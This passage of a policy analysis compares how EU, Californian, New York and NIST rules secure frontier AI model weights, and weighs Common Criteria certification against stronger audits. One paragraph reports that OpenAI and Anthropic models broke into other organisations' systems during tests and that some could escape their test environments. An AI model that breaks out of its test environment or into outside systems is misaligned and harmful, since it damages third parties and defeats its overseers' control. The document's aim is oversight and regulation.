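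If a provider falls short, the Commission can request changes, restrict sales of the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled. Article 93, given in full in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, lets the Commission request compliance measures for the duties in Articles 53 and 54, but the security duties are in Article 55. The evaluation is therefore important for security, because the Commission can request mitigation measures only after an evaluation has found a serious and substantiated concern. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

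So far the AI Office has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the 29th. One set covered the protection of models against physical, human and AI-related risks, along with outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

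On November 6 the AI Office again questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. It asked how many incidents had occurred and which ones affected Europe, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Reporting deadlines do not help with incidents that developers have not noticed, and Virkkunen said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

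Good records can help developers find past break-ins. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports that after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its evaluation runs and found three break-ins. It could not have done this if it had deleted the logs when each test ended.

Hardwareluxx also describes a legal dispute over whether the AI Act covers the break-ins. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so some specialists think it does not. A Commission official says the Act can apply if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The dispute matters for life-cycle evidence because the code's commitments, like ALC, cover the period before release. If the specialists are right, the Commission may struggle to enforce those commitments until a model goes on sale. As of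 October, the Commission had not found any breach or imposed a penalty.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by anyone inside or outside the company. The law lets developers choose the measures, so two companies could comply with very different levels of security. It does not require a configuration list or a procedure for handing weights to a partner.

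Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best model, the developer might therefore have to report the theft to the EU within five days but not have to report it to California. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

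New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety practices and to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

One document can serve several of these laws. METR (2025) drafted a model framework that marks which clauses come from the EU code and which from SB 53. METR interprets the code as requiring the framework to explain how the developer will meet the security commitment, so a company operating in both the EU and California would describe its protection of weights once.

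Illinois's SB 315 goes further by providing for audits from 2028. How much they add will depend on what the auditors examine. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its published framework could pass a company that perfectly follows a weak framework. Inspecting the storage systems and interviewing staff would bring the audit much closer to a Common Criteria evaluation.

### NIST's guidance on secure development

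The most detailed American guidance is voluntary. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A; Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) adds AI practices to NIST's existing framework for secure software development. It gives each task a priority and separates recommendations from things to consider. Three of its practices are close to ALC requirements.

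**Protecting weights (PS.1.3).** The developer should keep weights separate from training data, monitor their integrity continuously and give people only the access they need. Depending on the risk, it should add measures such as encryption, hashes, digital signatures, approval by several people and networks with no outside connection. A related task recommends that access to weights be indirect only and suggests that developers consider preventing all human access. An engineer could then run the model or start a training job but never open the weight files. The MSSR does not rule out human access even to very critical chip designs, which a few engineers must be able to read.

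**Checking data before use (PW.3).** The developer should analyse training, testing and fine-tuning data for signs of poisoning and tampering. It should also track where the data came from and record which data has no known source. For web pages, recording unknown sources is more realistic than requiring complete provenance. If a model behaved strangely, an evaluator could then examine the data of unknown origin first.

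**Planning the response to a flaw (RV.2.2).** The developer should decide in advance when it would stop using a model and when it would return to an earlier version. Its plans should allow for the time and cost of rebuilding the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o rollback is an example of returning to an earlier version.

For delivery, Booth and colleagues recommend giving customers hashes or signatures for a model and its components. They also recommend documenting the whole training process, although they rate the archiving task that includes this as low priority. They say training records are difficult to complete because the final weights exist only after training and fine-tuning, and developers cannot fully track everything that shaped them. They recommend that a developer document whatever its secure practices do not cover. Common Criteria does not allow documented gaps in a claimed component,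 because the evaluator must reach a verdict on every requirement.

NIST wrote the profile in response to an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation did not by itself withdraw the profile, which also cites NIST's separate responsibilities under a 2014 information security law. The profile has always been voluntary. Booth and colleagues describe it as a starting point and not a checklist, so it has no passing mark and no penalty for leaving a practice out. A customer can make the practices binding by writing them into a contract, including how each party will attest that it has followed them.

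NIST's planned overlays could make this guidance more specific. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed adapting the SP 800-53 control catalogue to five AI use cases, including one for AI developers. Like the SL5 draft, the overlays would specify which controls a developer should apply but not how an outsider should check them.

### The four topics compared

"Required" in the first row applies to developers that signed the code. The table covers duties and recommendations about the developer's own practices, so it leaves out the Illinois audits.

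| Instrument | Development security | Configuration records | Transfer of weights | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Required | Required for versions and model documentation | Required for encryption and tracking of copies | Required for serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | Required, with measures the developer chooses | Absent | Absent | Required for critical safety incidents |
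| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Required, with measures the developer chooses | Absent | Absent | Required for safety incidents |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended | Recommended |

The binding rules are weakest on configuration records. A regulator investigating a harmful model could learn that the developer had a security plan and reported the harm on time, but might find no reliable record of how the model was made.

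### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer's registry lists 14 copies of a model's weights, but a researcher made a fifteenth on a test machine eight months ago and forgot about it.

Outsiders could learn from a published framework that the company keeps a registry, but the framework would not help them find the missing copy. It does create a promise that a regulator can enforce and an employee can hold the company to. SB 53 relies mainly on this kind of evidence.

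In a self-assessment, the company's staff would compare the registry with its storage systems. They know those systems better than any outside assessor and could search all of them. But the team that maintains the registry may also check it, and would probably not search a machine it had forgotten. An open letter described by Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, argues that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations of this kind, and urges the EU to build the capacity to verify them.

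An outside audit removes that conflict, but audits vary widely in what they check. An auditor who only reads the registry policy and interviews its owner would miss the fifteenth copy, but might find it by scanning the network. The EU code requires outside security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, and then "as appropriate", so a company confident in its security team could reasonably conclude that it needs none.

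A Common Criteria evaluator would follow listed work units and record the basis for each verdict. She might pick one week from the access logs and match every copy operation to a registry entry. If she picked the wrong week, she too would miss the fifteenth copy, but her record would let another evaluator see exactly what she checked and choose a different week.

Patel points out that a correct refusal is harder to prove in a test than a success. If a device rejects a wrong password over an encrypted connection, the recording shows that the connection closed but not why. Similarly, an evaluator who tries and fails to copy weights to an unmanaged laptop can't tell whether a control blocked the copy or the cable was faulty. She should repeat the attempt with a permitted device and confirm that the copy succeeds.

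These four kinds of evidence are ordered by how much someone independent can verify. The order does not prove that companies with stronger evidence suffer fewer thefts. The study of certified products by Janovsky and colleagues cannot settle this because it measured vulnerabilities, not thefts.

### The case for adding a Common Criteria evaluation

The main argument for a Common Criteria evaluation is that it would supply a method, a trained evaluator, a second body to review the evaluator's work, and a public result, all of which the existing rules lack. It would also bring configuration records up to the standard of the other three topics.

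Evaluations often take months to years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Patel. Those figures are for ordinary IT products. A developer with several data halls could pay more, but the fee would still be small for a frontier company. If 15 providers each paid $500,000, the total would be $7.5 million. The time engineers spend preparing evidence and any delay to a release would be a bigger burden than the fee.

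A more serious objection is that evaluation may take too long. Under the EU code, a signatory must generally update the Model Report for its most capable models at least every six months. An evaluation that took a year would span two of those updates, and the certified version might be out of use before the certificate arrived. Certifying the training site would avoid much of this problem, because buildings and access rules change more slowly than models.

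More than thirty countries belong to the arrangement for recognising Common Criteria certificates, but recognition generally stops at EAL2 unless the product follows an internationally agreed protection profile. Site security, the part of the evaluation that matters most here, begins at EAL3, so other members would not have to accept it.

A developer could also define the evaluation too narrowly. Patel warns that an ST can assign so many security functions to the operational environment that little remains to evaluate. An AI developer might assume that its cloud host protects the servers, its landlord guards the building and its customers monitor misuse. Each assumption might be reasonable, but the certificate would cover only a small part of the protection around the weights.

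### The case for stronger audits under existing rules

The alternative is to improve the checks that regulators can already demand. The AI Office has legal powers over every provider of a systemic-risk model, including those that would never volunteer for a certificate. The EU could revise the code to require an outside security review of every signatory, with a site visit and a published list of checks. For the registry of weights, the list might be:

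1. Choose 20 entries at random and confirm that each copy is where the registry places it.
2. Search three storage systems for large files that resemble model weights, and match each one to an entry.
3. Choose five deleted copies and examine the destruction records.
4. Attempt an unauthorised copy and confirm that the alert reaches someone who responds.

These suggested checks would take days and would not require a Security Target or a certificate. The second would have a fair chance of finding the fifteenth copy.

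The public cost would be higher than for certification, which the developer pays for. In 2025 the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter called for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 across the teams implementing the Act. They warned that the EU would have to change how it recruits, because few people have the necessary skills and AI companies pay them well. Site visits would add to that work. The auditors would have to meet strict security rules, because they would need access to some of the most valuable secrets in the industry.

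A revised code would also remain voluntary. A provider that disliked the new reviews could refuse to sign and try to show compliance another way, and the AI Office would then have to judge unfamiliar measures.

Stronger audits still look like a better first step than certification. They would reach all the relevant developers sooner, and they could adopt the most useful part of Common Criteria, its exact list of what an evaluator must check, without the rest. Certification could follow for training sites that rarely change. The code already allows signatories to rely on international standards where these cover its provisions, so a developer with a site certificate could submit it as evidence in its Model Report.
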